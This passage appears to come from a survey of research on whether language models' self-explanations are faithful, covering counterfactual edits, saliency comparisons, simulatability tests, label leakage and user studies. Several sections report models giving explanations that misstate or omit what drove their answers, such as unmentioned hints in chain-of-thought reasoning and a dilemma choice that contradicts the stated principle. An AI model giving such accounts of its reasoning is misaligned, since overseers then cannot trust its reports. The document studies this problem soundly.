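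Madsen and colleagues ran these checks on five models and four tasks, and also had the models redact the texts. The results varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. On film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and the model's own redactions for Falcon 40B. The largest Llama 2 produced reliable counterfactuals only on film reviews, while its word lists were reliable only on an inference task and a set of very simple questions. Rewording the prompts made little difference. A user therefore can't assume that a model that writes reliable counterfactuals will also list the right words.

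A failed check shows only that this prompt produced a wrong explanation, since another prompt might have worked. The researchers also discarded every text that the model misclassified, so the results don't show how well models explain their mistakes.

### Comparing the words behind the answer and the reasons

The sentence about bored viewers is harder to test. Atanasova and colleagues' insertion test can detect whether it omits an added word, but the test requires editing the input. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* proposes CC-SHAP, a measure that compares the saliency map of the answer with that of the explanation, without editing the input.

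For each token that the model writes, the method estimates the Shapley value φⱼ of every input token j. It converts these values into shares, so that the answer and the explanation are on the same scale:

rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

An explanation has many tokens, so the method averages each input token's shares over all of them. This gives one list of average shares for the prediction, C(P), and one for the explanation, C(E). The score is

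CC-SHAP = 1 − DIV(C(P) ‖ C(E))

where DIV is the cosine distance between the two lists. The score is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exact opposites.

Suppose "dull", "slow" and "long" have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the label, and the other words have none. If their shares for the explanation are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is 0.98. If they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the score falls to 0.46, because the model relied mainly on "dull" for the label and on "long" for the explanation.

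The paper reports scores for eleven models, from GPT-2 to Falcon 40B. On three tasks, the average score for explanations written after the answer was never above 0.25 and was sometimes below zero. Versions trained for conversation tended to score higher than the base models. Mistral 7B, for example, scored −0.08 on natural language inference before this training and 0.18 after it. By this measure, the models used largely different parts of the input for their answers and their explanations.

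The low scores do not prove that the explanations were false. A written explanation contains words like "because" and nouns repeated for grammar, which may depend on different input words than the label does, and the average gives them the same weight as the words that give the reason. A high score would not prove that an explanation was true either. CC-SHAP measures which input words the model used, not what it wrote about them, so a model could rely on "dull" for both the label and the explanation and still write that "dull" is a compliment. The paper therefore treats consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

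It also ran seven earlier tests on the same models, and the results differed widely. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on natural language inference, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1 to 65 per cent, depending on the test. The pass rate on a single test is therefore a poor measure of faithfulness in general.

### Naming the decisive words first

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tried a prompt that combines the word list and the edit. After answering, the model must list the words, phrases or sentences that led to its answer, then alter them so that its answer changes to a given target. The researchers compared this with a prompt for the revised text alone.

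The experiments covered seven models on six data sets. The tasks were yes-or-no decisions about people (such as whether to grant a loan), predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, classifying financial posts and film reviews, arithmetic, and natural language inference. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of edits that produced the target answer in a new session, first for the direct prompt and then for the prompt that asks for the decisive words.

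| Model | Decisions | Income | Financial posts | Film reviews | Arithmetic | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 → 30 | 6 → 26 | 65 → 52 | 42 → 24 | 4 → 0.6 | 61 → 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 → 47 | 67 → 69 | 88 → 93 | 94 → 83 | 13 → 10 | 87 → 91 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 → 84 | 68 → 58 | 82 → 86 | 84 → 95 | 6 → 2 | 58 → 86 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 84 → 60 | 53 → 37 | 82 → 72 | 98 → 83 | 0 → 74 | 84 → 72 |
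| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 17 | 0 → 0 | 86 → 80 | 98 → 73 | 2 → 0 | 91 → 67 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84 → 46 | 100 → 46 | 75 → 85 | 99 → 86 | 6 → 5 | 23 → 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 84 → 70 | 34 → 29 | 77 → 64 | 92 → 76 | 3 → 4 | 72 → 56 |

Naming the words first lowered success in 30 of the 42 comparisons and raised it in 11. On decisions about people it did worse with every model. (Gemma 2 9B seldom produced a usable revision for decisions, income or arithmetic, so its figures there mean little.)

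The two largest gains are doubtful. In the paper's table, Mistral Small scores 74 per cent on arithmetic in a new session and 1 per cent with the conversation visible. When the researchers repeated the experiment with more randomness in the models' outputs, the figures were 1 and 67 per cent, so the first pair has probably been swapped. Gemma 2 27B's gain on inference also disappeared in the repetition, with scores of 73 per cent for the direct prompt and 70 per cent for the other prompt.

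Mistral 7B's gain on inference did hold up, but its successful edits changed 78 per cent of the text, up from 29 per cent. The result was better for Gemma 2 27B on financial posts, where success rose by ten points and the average successful edit shrank from 51 to 18 per cent of the text.

The comparison has a flaw that could explain many of the losses. The prompt that has the model list the decisive words also includes an instruction to keep changes to a minimum, and the direct prompt does not. That instruction may lower success by itself.

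*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* avoids this flaw by asking for minimal edits in both conditions. It tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and natural language inference. When the models named the important words first, they made smaller edits, but those edits changed the models' own labels less often. If the listed words had determined the label, restricting the edits to them should have reduced the rate of label changes only slightly.

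The edits nevertheless looked more sensible. The paper measures the share of changes that fall on words people had marked as evidence:

ESMP = TP / (TP + FP)

TP counts the changes inside the marked passages, and FP counts the others. If people marked "dull" and "slow", and a model changes those two words and "film", its score is 2/3. Naming the words first raised this score but lowered the share of edits that worked. The paper concludes that the edits reflected the structure of the prompt rather than what drove the model's decision.

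Larger models did better on both measures. With each doubling in size, the share of edits that changed the model's label rose by about 12 percentage points. In experiments by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model beat the 8-billion-parameter one on all six tasks with the direct prompt. This contradicts their statement that smaller models tended to do better.

### How close the edits come to the boundary

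An edit that changes the label may still be uninformative if it changes far more than necessary. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured this excess exactly by using data sets small enough to search completely. They used simplified data about income, house prices and heart disease, with two to four features each, and wrote out every combination as text, which gave between 1,600 and 1,936 inputs per data set. They then asked a model to classify all of them and found the smallest change that would alter its answer for each input.

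They measured distance as the change in each feature relative to its range, averaged over the features. An edit's excess distance is how much farther it goes than the nearest input that would have worked:

ED = d(original, edit) − d(original, nearest input with the other answer)

The house data have four features, and the number of bedrooms runs from one to five, so adding one bedroom is a distance of 1/4 ÷ 4, or 0.06, and adding four is a distance of 0.25. If one extra bedroom would have changed the answer but the model adds four, the excess distance is 0.19.

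When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the seven models usually changed the input more than necessary. The edits by OpenAI's o3 changed its answer every time, but their average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, o3 often chose the largest house the data allowed, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. This edit changes the answer, but it shows only that bigger houses cost more.

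When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually made edits too small to change their predictions. On the income data, the average share of successful edits fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Successful edits were close to the decision boundary, with o3's excess distance at most 0.02 on all three data sets. Averaged over all models and data sets, edits were exactly minimal in 3 per cent of cases without the instruction and 15 per cent with it.

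Several simple explanations don't account for this failure. Llama 3.3 gave similar results across 20 rewordings of the prompts. Its answers varied near the boundary, but 91 per cent of its failed edits still failed in all 50 versions of the classification question. The reasoning models could also work out distances, choosing the closest of four inputs at least 98 per cent of the time.

The written reasoning of a DeepSeek-R1 model suggests a better explanation. In 30 randomly chosen cases, its reasoning compared the sizes of possible edits correctly but never addressed how it would classify the result. It often treated the classifier as a separate model that it could not examine. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised success only from 21 to 23 per cent. Mayne and colleagues suggest that training doesn't encourage models to learn such predictions because it never rewards them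 for predicting their answers in a separate session.

These inputs are much simpler than ordinary text, and Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse when inputs have more features. A film review can also be edited in far more ways, so nobody could establish that a model's edit was the smallest possible.

### What a reader can still learn

In a later paper, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) defend self-explanations. They tested whether a model's prose explanations help predict its answers on similar inputs. The 18 models they tested included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. For instance, a model might read a description of a patient, decide whether the patient had heart disease and explain its decision. Five other language models then predicted its answer for another patient, first without the explanation and then with it.

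The other patient came from the same real data set and differed in at most two features. Seven data sets supplied 1,000 such pairs each. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent, which means the explanation has removed 30 per cent of the errors. The measured gains ranged from 11 per cent for the weakest model to about 37 per cent for the best, and by task from 6 per cent on moral dilemmas to 43 per cent on diabetes.

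The 2025 and 2026 results are compatible, because a reader can predict many of a model's answers without knowing exactly where the answer changes. Suppose a model rates a patient as high-risk whenever the blood pressure is at least 128. For a patient at 135, its explanation is that the pressure is high. A reader can infer that the model would probably rate the same patient as low-risk at 110. But if the model has to find the smallest change that would make the rating low-risk, it may produce 130, which is still high-risk, or 110, which is a larger change than necessary.

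The design of the tests fits this account. In the 2025 experiments, the models' unrestricted edits nearly always worked, so the models usually changed the features in the right direction. The 2026 experiments sorted numerical features into broad ranges, such as ages 40 to 50, so fewer predictions depended on a precise threshold. They also credited explanations for any improvement over the baseline, while the 2025 experiments tested whether each edit worked and measured how far it overshot.

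The newer models may account for part of the contrast, since no model appears in both papers. Testing this would require asking the same model for both kinds of explanation on the same inputs.

The 2026 paper also tested whether a model's own explanation helps predictions more than another model's. The researchers replaced it with an explanation from a different company's model that had given the same answer. Predictions were slightly worse in all five model families. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent, and for Gemma 3 from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent. The replacement explanations thus provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the benefit. Hong and Roth also found that one model's step-by-step reasoning helps predict another's answers, though less well than the second model's own reasoning does.

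Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. A model's general beliefs, for example about heart disease, might instead affect both its explanations and its answers about other patients. This would produce the same advantage even if the model had no access to the computation behind the answer it was explaining. Either way, most of what the explanations conveyed was a sensible account of the case, which another model could also have written.

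### Influences that the explanation omits

An explanation that usually helps can still omit the decisive factor. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. That principle implies continuing straight in both cases, so a reader who believed the explanation would have predicted the second choice incorrectly. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

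Such failures also occurred outside moral dilemmas. Depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer in roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases, with the highest rate for the smallest models. The features most often involved were usually not sensitive ones. In the income task, failures were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. This suggests that models' descriptions of how they combine relevant facts are often inaccurate, even when there is no obvious reason to hide anything.

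Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, but it can still omit things that influenced the answer. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to the question, such as a suggested answer. If the model changes its answer to match the hint but doesn't mention the hint in its reasoning, it has left out something that influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports omissions of this kind. According to Mayne and colleagues, newer models follow such hints less often. The test will then find fewer omissions, even if models remain just as likely to leave out other influences.

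Randomness complicates all these tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that a model can give different answers and explanations when given the same input twice, so a single run can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. GPT-5.2's reversal could have been chance, since the researchers collected only one answer per input, but Claude's similar reversal makes that less likely.

Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of randomness by running two of their models repeatedly. Someone who always predicted the most common answer would have reached a gain of 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, while the gain from the explanations was about 35 per cent for each model. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100 per cent for Qwen and a seventh for Gemma.

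### When the three accounts agree

A user who has a word list, an edit and a free-text rationale from the same model can also compare them with each other. If the model lists "dull" and "slow" but changes its label after an edit to "long" alone, the list left out a word that matters. Such a mismatch shows that at least one explanation is incomplete, though not necessarily false. In the toy classifier with a threshold of 0.5, one counterfactual changes the first feature and another changes the other two, and both are correct. Explanations contradict each other only if they make conflicting claims, for example if the model also writes that the film's length made no difference.

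Researchers have mostly measured agreement by comparing the words a model names with those that other methods select. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl, 2024) made this comparison for four models on sentiment, forced labour and climate claims. The words the models named performed well in tests of faithfulness, whereas the saliency methods often selected tokens that were part of the text's structure or formatting. The disagreement alone can't show whether the models left out tokens that affected their outputs, such as line breaks, or the saliency maps were wrong because the methods picked up noise.

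*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, 2024) compares self-explanations with saliency methods based on attention and gradients. It compares them separately with human judgement, because a self-explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

Agreement between a model's own explanations is even weaker evidence, because they can share the same mistake. Within one conversation, the model's earlier explanations are part of its input when it writes the next one. If a prompt asks the model to list the decisive words and then edit those words, the list and the edit will necessarily agree. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, edits made this way matched people's choices better but changed the model's label less often.

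Asking for each explanation in a separate session prevents copying, but the explanations still come from the same model and may reflect the same assumptions about what makes a review negative. Using a second model only partly solves this, because it may have learned similar assumptions from similar texts.

Suppose a review calls a film dull and slow and ends with "2/10", and the model bases its negative label on the rating, much as the classifier that MiCE examined sometimes did. When asked to explain the label, the model could list "dull" and "slow" as the important words, replace them with "gripping" and "brisk" in its counterfactual, and write a rationale about bored viewers. The three explanations would agree with each other but be wrong. Running the edited review in a new session would reveal the mistake, because the unchanged rating would still lead to a negative label.

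## Whether combined explanations help a reader predict the model

Rerunning the model on an edited review can expose a mistake that all three explanations share, but the reader still has to see the result and interpret it correctly. Justifying hybrid explanations therefore requires evidence about readers. If combining explanations gives a more accurate picture of a model, people who see the combination should predict the model's outputs better than people who see only one of the explanations.

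### The comparison a fair test needs

An experimenter needs at least five groups of readers to test whether a saliency map and a counterfactual work better together. One group sees no explanation, one sees only the map, one sees only the counterfactual, and one sees both. The fifth sees as much material as the combination contains, but all of one kind, such as several counterfactuals. Without this group, any benefit from the combination could be due to its readers having more material and spending more time on it.

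In a hypothetical study, readers predict 60 per cent of the model's outputs correctly without an explanation, 68 per cent with a saliency map, 66 per cent with a counterfactual, 72 per cent with both, and 71 per cent with several counterfactuals. The combination's 12-point gain over no explanation is weak evidence for combining, because the map alone gives a gain of 8 points. The combination beats the map by 4 points, but it beats several counterfactuals, the control for length, by only 1 point.

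Four experiments come closest to this design. Hase and Bansal tested their Composite on students. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, asked people who had already seen SHAP scores to predict a model's output on edited texts. Hong and Roth compared verbalized saliency scores with free-text rationales, using a language model as the reader. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, showed people highlights or text and asked whether a model's answers were right, which tests utility rather than simulatability.

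| Study | No explanation | Kinds shown alone | Combination of kinds | Control for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | Yes | Saliency map, counterfactual | Yes, with two other forms | No |
| Wu and colleagues | No | Saliency map | No | No |
| Hong and Roth | Yes | Verbalized saliency, free-text rationale | No | Partial |
| Pafla and colleagues | Yes | Highlight, free-text rationale | No | Partial |

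### Four explanations at once

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They made 2,166 predictions about two kinds of classifier, one for sentences from film reviews and one for people's incomes. Each test used a single explanation method.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the new inputs again. The counterfactual test, which used edited inputs, also compared predictions made before and after participants saw explanations. Half of the edits changed the model's output.

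The table shows how much accuracy changed after people saw the explanations, in percentage points, with 95 per cent margins of error. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the other two combine both data sets.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME scores | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
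| Edits that change the output | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Rule that predicts the output | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Similar training example | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Composite of all four | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

The Composite had no clear effect in any column. On film reviews, its true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 7-point loss to a 15-point gain. The experiment was too small to determine whether the Composite helps, because its 39 tests were spread over ten pairs of method and data set, some with only three or four participants.

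The most discouraging result is for incomes, where LIME scores alone raised accuracy by 11 points but the Composite, which included them, raised it by almost nothing. The extra explanations may have distracted people from the useful one, but the difference between the two results has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so it could also be due to chance.

The Composite did better in the counterfactual test than in the forward test, though these differences are also within the margin of error. In the forward test, people couldn't look back at the explanations while predicting. Some participants told Hase and Bansal they had trouble remembering what they had learned, and four explanations per example would presumably make remembering harder.

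One example shows how a saliency map and a counterfactual may not help even when a reader sees both. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict its label for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which was negative. After they had seen explanations, only 7 of 13 predictions were right.

The counterfactual replaced "bittersweet" with "sappy", "form" with "link" and "rich" with "unique". LIME gave every word it listed a weight below 0.04, so its map didn't single out any of the replaced words as important. A reader with both explanations still couldn't tell which replacement had changed the label, or whether "teary" would have the same effect as "sappy".

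Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". The Composite scored 4.47 for reviews and 5.10 for incomes, close behind LIME at 4.78 and 5.36, although of the two only LIME clearly improved participants' predictions on incomes.

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher-rated explanations were associated with better predictions in the counterfactual test. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so a modest link is possible. Even so, the result means that a hybrid's high ratings can't replace a test of what its readers can predict. The later study of heat maps and GPT-3.5 text also supports this conclusion.

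### Edits chosen to contradict the saliency map

Wu and colleagues proposed showing a saliency map as a summary, together with only a few edits on which the map is misleading, because a long list of edited texts would overwhelm readers. Polyjuice, the editor they built from GPT-2, writes many variations of a text. A program then uses the map's SHAP scores to predict how much each edit should change the explained model's output, and picks edits for which the actual change is very different.

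In their example, a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing was 98.2 per cent confident that "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" duplicated "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" The word "friend" had a low SHAP score in the second question, yet replacing it with "woman" changed the output to "not duplicate". The phrase "in depression" had a high score, but replacing it with "suicidal" did not change the output, so only the first edit is a counterfactual in the strict sense.

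Thirteen graduate students with experience of explanation methods took part in the study. In each round they saw a pair of questions, the model's output and the SHAP scores. They could then try up to ten edits of their own and see the model's output on each. Finally, they predicted its output on six new edits. Two were random edits from Polyjuice, two were ones Polyjuice had selected as surprising, and two were other graduate students' attempts at surprising edits.

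Participants were wrong about 45 per cent (± 6) of Polyjuice's surprising edits, the highest error rate of the three. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Wu and colleagues treat a high rate as a good result because it means showing people these edits would give them new information.

The program chose edits that contradict the SHAP scores, so someone who relied on the scores would be expected to get many of the edits wrong. The error rate is therefore not an estimate of how often a saliency map misleads people about ordinary edits. Experienced users can still misjudge the model, though, even with a map and after trying out half a dozen edits.

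This may be because participants learned little about the lower-scoring words. In 84 per cent of their edits, they changed words whose scores were in the top 15 per cent. They could also draw wrong conclusions about words they had tested. One participant found that replacing "help" with "play with" changed the output, and wrongly assumed that replacing it with "find" would do the same.

The study didn't have anyone make further predictions after seeing the map together with the selected edits. That test matters most for hybrid explanations, and without it we don't know whether the combination would have helped. A reader who learns that "woman" changes the output may still not know what effect "colleague" would have. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) presents the result as a sign of possible weaknesses in the explained model, not as evidence about readers' understanding.

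There was also no group without SHAP scores, so the scores may have helped, hindered or made no difference. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) provides some evidence from a related task, in which people used an explanation to work out how changing a feature would affect a prediction. Those with SHAP scores generally did no better than chance, like those with no explanation. Some people with LIME scores did very well, but accuracy varied more within that group. A positive SHAP score doesn't mean increasing the feature would increase the prediction, so readers who assume it does will make mistakes.

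### A language model as the reader

Experiments with people are slow, and small ones give wide margins of error. Hong and Roth avoided these problems by having GPT-5-mini predict the answers of three open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test made up of questions people wrote about Wikipedia passages, including some unanswerable ones.

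Both questions in a pair concern the same passage. The model answers the first question, and the explanation covers that answer. GPT-5-mini then predicts the model's answer to the second question, with and without the explanation. The second question, which Hong and Roth call counterfactual, is a separate question rather than an edited version of the first.

The saliency scores came from a method that hides parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. A template turned the highest-scoring sentence, the highest-scoring token or both into a written explanation, and in another condition GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same evidence as a fluent sentence. The models being explained also wrote free-text rationales, either step-by-step reasoning before the answer or a short justification after it.

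The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points. The last two columns show the Llama results with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor and the average length of the Llama explanations.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 predicting | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 17.9 | 31 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 3.9 | 36 |
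| Top sentence and top token | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 3.9 | 45 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 26 |
| Fluent rewrite of the saliency evidence | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 31 |
| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 10 |

Length doesn't explain these differences. For Llama, the step-by-step reasoning and the fluent rewrite were equally long, but their gains were 24.0 and 1.7 points. Hong and Roth also replaced Llama's top sentence with a random sentence from the passage as a control, and the gain fell from 16.9 points to 4.5.

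More evidence of the same kind can help. Quoting three sentences instead of one raised the average gain across the models from 13.8 to 16.9 points. A combined explanation that beat a single quoted sentence by three points would therefore be no better than a longer saliency explanation.

The template that Hong and Roth call hybrid contains only saliency evidence. No condition paired saliency scores with a rationale, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the two complement each other. With GPT-5-mini as the predictor, adding the token to the sentence nearly halved the gain for Llama. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the two conditions gave the same gain, so the extra information may only hurt GPT-5-mini's predictions.

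A larger problem is that it is unclear whether the predictor, GPT-5-mini, received the passage. According to the paper's method description it did, but the prompts printed in the appendix contain only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. If GPT-5-mini didn't have the passage, an explanation could help simply by quoting part of it.

This would explain several of the results. In one example, the top sentence states that Arthur Woolf invented a way to reduce heating and cooling in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. The fluent rewrite keeps only the patent, because the first question was about it. A predictor without the passage could answer a second question about 1804 from the full sentence but not from the rewrite, and a single token would rarely help.

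In another example, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini guessed that the model would answer 1890. According to the step-by-step reasoning for the first answer, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. Given this reasoning, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The explanation practically contained the answer to the second question, so GPT-5-mini could predict correctly without any insight into the model.

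Hong and Roth tested how much of the reasoning was specific to a model by giving the predictor one model's reasoning to predict another's answers. They report that Llama's reasoning gave a gain of 24.0 points in predicting Llama's own answers and an average gain of 18.2 points in predicting those of the other two models. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

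Comparing 24.0 with 18.2 overstates the model-specific part of the gain, because the two figures concern different target models. Mistral's answers were harder to predict even with Mistral's own reasoning, which gave a gain of 18.4 points, compared with 16.3 for Llama's reasoning. For Qwen, the gains were 22.3 with its own reasoning and 20.1 with Llama's. Substituting Llama's reasoning therefore reduced the gain by about 2 points in each case. Across all six substitutions, another model's reasoning retained about 91 per cent of the average gain, similar to what Mayne and colleagues found when they exchanged explanations between newer models.

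A second experiment supports the same conclusion for saliency explanations. Hong and Roth trained a small student model to imitate each target model's answers, with or without the target's explanations in the training data. At test time, the student saw the passage but no explanation. Training on top-sentence explanations changed the student's accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points, so it learned almost nothing lasting from them about the target models. Training on step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 15.3 points when the target was Llama, but by only 3.3 when it was Mistral.

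### Explanations that give the answer away

An explanation can pass a simulation test without describing the model, either by giving the reader the answer to the next question or by revealing the label, which researchers call label leakage. Hybrids are especially prone to label leakage in forward tests. If a classifier has only two labels and the reader sees a counterfactual marked "positive", the reader can infer that the model labelled the original negative. The hybrid would therefore get a perfect score even if its saliency map and rationale were useless.

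In 2020, Hase, Bansal and two co-authors proposed a partial remedy called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). A model first predicts the label from each explanation alone. If it predicts correctly, the explanation counts as leaking. LAS then measures how much the explanations improve prediction in the leaking and non-leaking groups, and averages the two results with equal weight. If 90 leaking explanations raise accuracy by 30 points and 10 non-leaking ones raise it by 2, the ordinary average is 27.2 points, but LAS is 16.

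Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, point out that LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks, because one group is then empty. Their own method tries to remove the leak from each free-text rationale and measure what is left. It has three steps:

1. A small model learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. Integrated Gradients shows which words it relies on, and these are treated as the leak. The model is deliberately simple, so that it picks up giveaway phrases rather than reasoning.
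2. An editor modelled on MiCE rewrites those words to suit each possible label in turn. "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False", while the surrounding facts stay the same.
3. An evaluator learns to predict the correct label from the question and all these versions of the rationale. A penalty discourages it from relying on words that change from one version to another.

RORA thus uses a saliency map and counterfactual editing to judge a free-text rationale. Its score is the average of

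log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x)

where x is the question, r the rationale and y the correct label. Φ is the evaluator, and Θ is a similar model that never sees a rationale. If Θ gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 and Φ gives it 0.9, the rationale scores log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. One good rationale states that Chuck Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. A sound measure should give this rationale a high score, give it nearly the same score when "The answer is True" is added, and give that sentence alone a low score. The table compares RORA with LAS and with the plain gain in accuracy.

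| Rationale | RORA | Gain in accuracy | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| Relevant facts and the answer | 0.119 | 0.406 | undefined |
| Question and answer restated as a sentence | 0.043 | 0.376 | 0.131 |
| Answer alone | 0.038 | 0.406 | undefined |

Only RORA ranks the rationales in a sensible order. LAS, for example, ranks the restated question above the facts. RORA's scores also correlated moderately (0.36) with human ratings of individual rationales, compared with 0.05 for REV, another measure meant to discount leakage.

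RORA rewards information that supports the correct label, whether or not the explained model used it, so it does not measure faithfulness. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't check whether a rationale is factual. It also depends on the saliency map in the first step, because a leak that the map misses will still raise the score.

With two changes, the same formula could measure what a rationale adds to a hybrid. The label y would be the explained model's output, and both Φ and Θ would receive the saliency map, s:

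log p_Φ(y | x, s, r) − log p_Θ(y | x, s)

A score near zero would mean that the rationale added little or no information about the output beyond what was in the saliency map. Jiang and colleagues applied their method only to standalone free-text rationales.

### Accuracy, time and trust

Many people who read explanations want to know whether an output is right, rather than what the model will do next. Pafla and colleagues studied this with 136 participants. Each saw eight questions about short passages, along with answers that supposedly came from an AI system. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had to identify them with the help of one type of explanation or none.

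Some participants saw highlights from one of two saliency methods or from other people. Others saw text written by ChatGPT or by people, or an extract from the passage. Most people highlight few words, so the researchers limited the saliency methods to 15, about the human average. This controls for length among the highlights, but the results can't be used to compare highlights with text, because the two groups answered different questions and no one saw both together.

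One question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The passage gives it as "Khagan", but the model answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The highlight marked "posthumously declared", which appears just before the model's answer in the passage. This may well show why the model chose the wrong answer, but to a hurried reader it looks like evidence that the answer is correct.

The explanations produced no significant differences in accuracy. People without any explanation actually did better than those who saw human highlights, ChatGPT's text or one of the two types of machine highlight. The results for the other measures did not follow accuracy:

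- Highlights from Integrated Gradients had the lowest scores for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but the people who saw them were the most accurate.
- Those people also took longer than people who saw human highlights or only the answer marked in the passage. Perhaps the unconvincing highlights made them check the passage more carefully.
- Participants trusted extracts from the passage more than ChatGPT's explanations.
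- Across participants, those who trusted the system more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to be less accurate.

Pafla and colleagues note that the negative link between trust and accuracy is partly due to the experiment's design, because distrustful people judge more accurately when a system is wrong half the time. Suppose an explanation raises the share of right answers people accept from 70 to 80 per cent, and the share of wrong answers they accept from 30 to 40 per cent. If half the answers are wrong, people's judgements remain 70 per cent accurate. If only a tenth are wrong, their accuracy rises from 70 to 78 per cent, even though they catch fewer errors. Experiments therefore have to report how often people accept wrong answers separately from how accurate their judgements are overall.

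ChatGPT's explanations were also an unusually hard test, because ChatGPT was prompted to explain why the given answer was correct even when it wasn't, and had no information about the model that produced the answer. The results show how persuasive text can affect readers, but not how they would respond to a rationale that tried to describe the model accurately.

Other research gives little reason to expect explanations to help by default. Pafla and colleagues cite a review that found only nine suitable studies among hundreds, and no significant improvement in classification when people had explanations as well as a model's output. They also cite experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept the output whether or not it was correct. People over-relied on the model in the same way in the experiments with conversational explanations.

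### Exposing a false rationale

These findings support the objection that hybrids give people more to read and more reasons to believe the model. The evidence that they persuade people is stronger than the evidence that they burden them. Pafla and colleagues measured time and mental effort, but only for single explanations. Hase and Bansal let people read the Composite at their own pace and did not control for reading time. The Composite's poor result for incomes is consistent with people having too much to take in, but is too uncertain to show that they did.

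Defenders of hybrids can reply that different kinds of explanation may contradict each other. A free-text rationale may convince a reader that the model labelled a review negative because its author was bored. If a counterfactual then shows that changing "2/10" to "8/10" while keeping every complaint makes the label positive, the reader has good reason to doubt the rationale. Combining the two could therefore reduce over-reliance on a false explanation.

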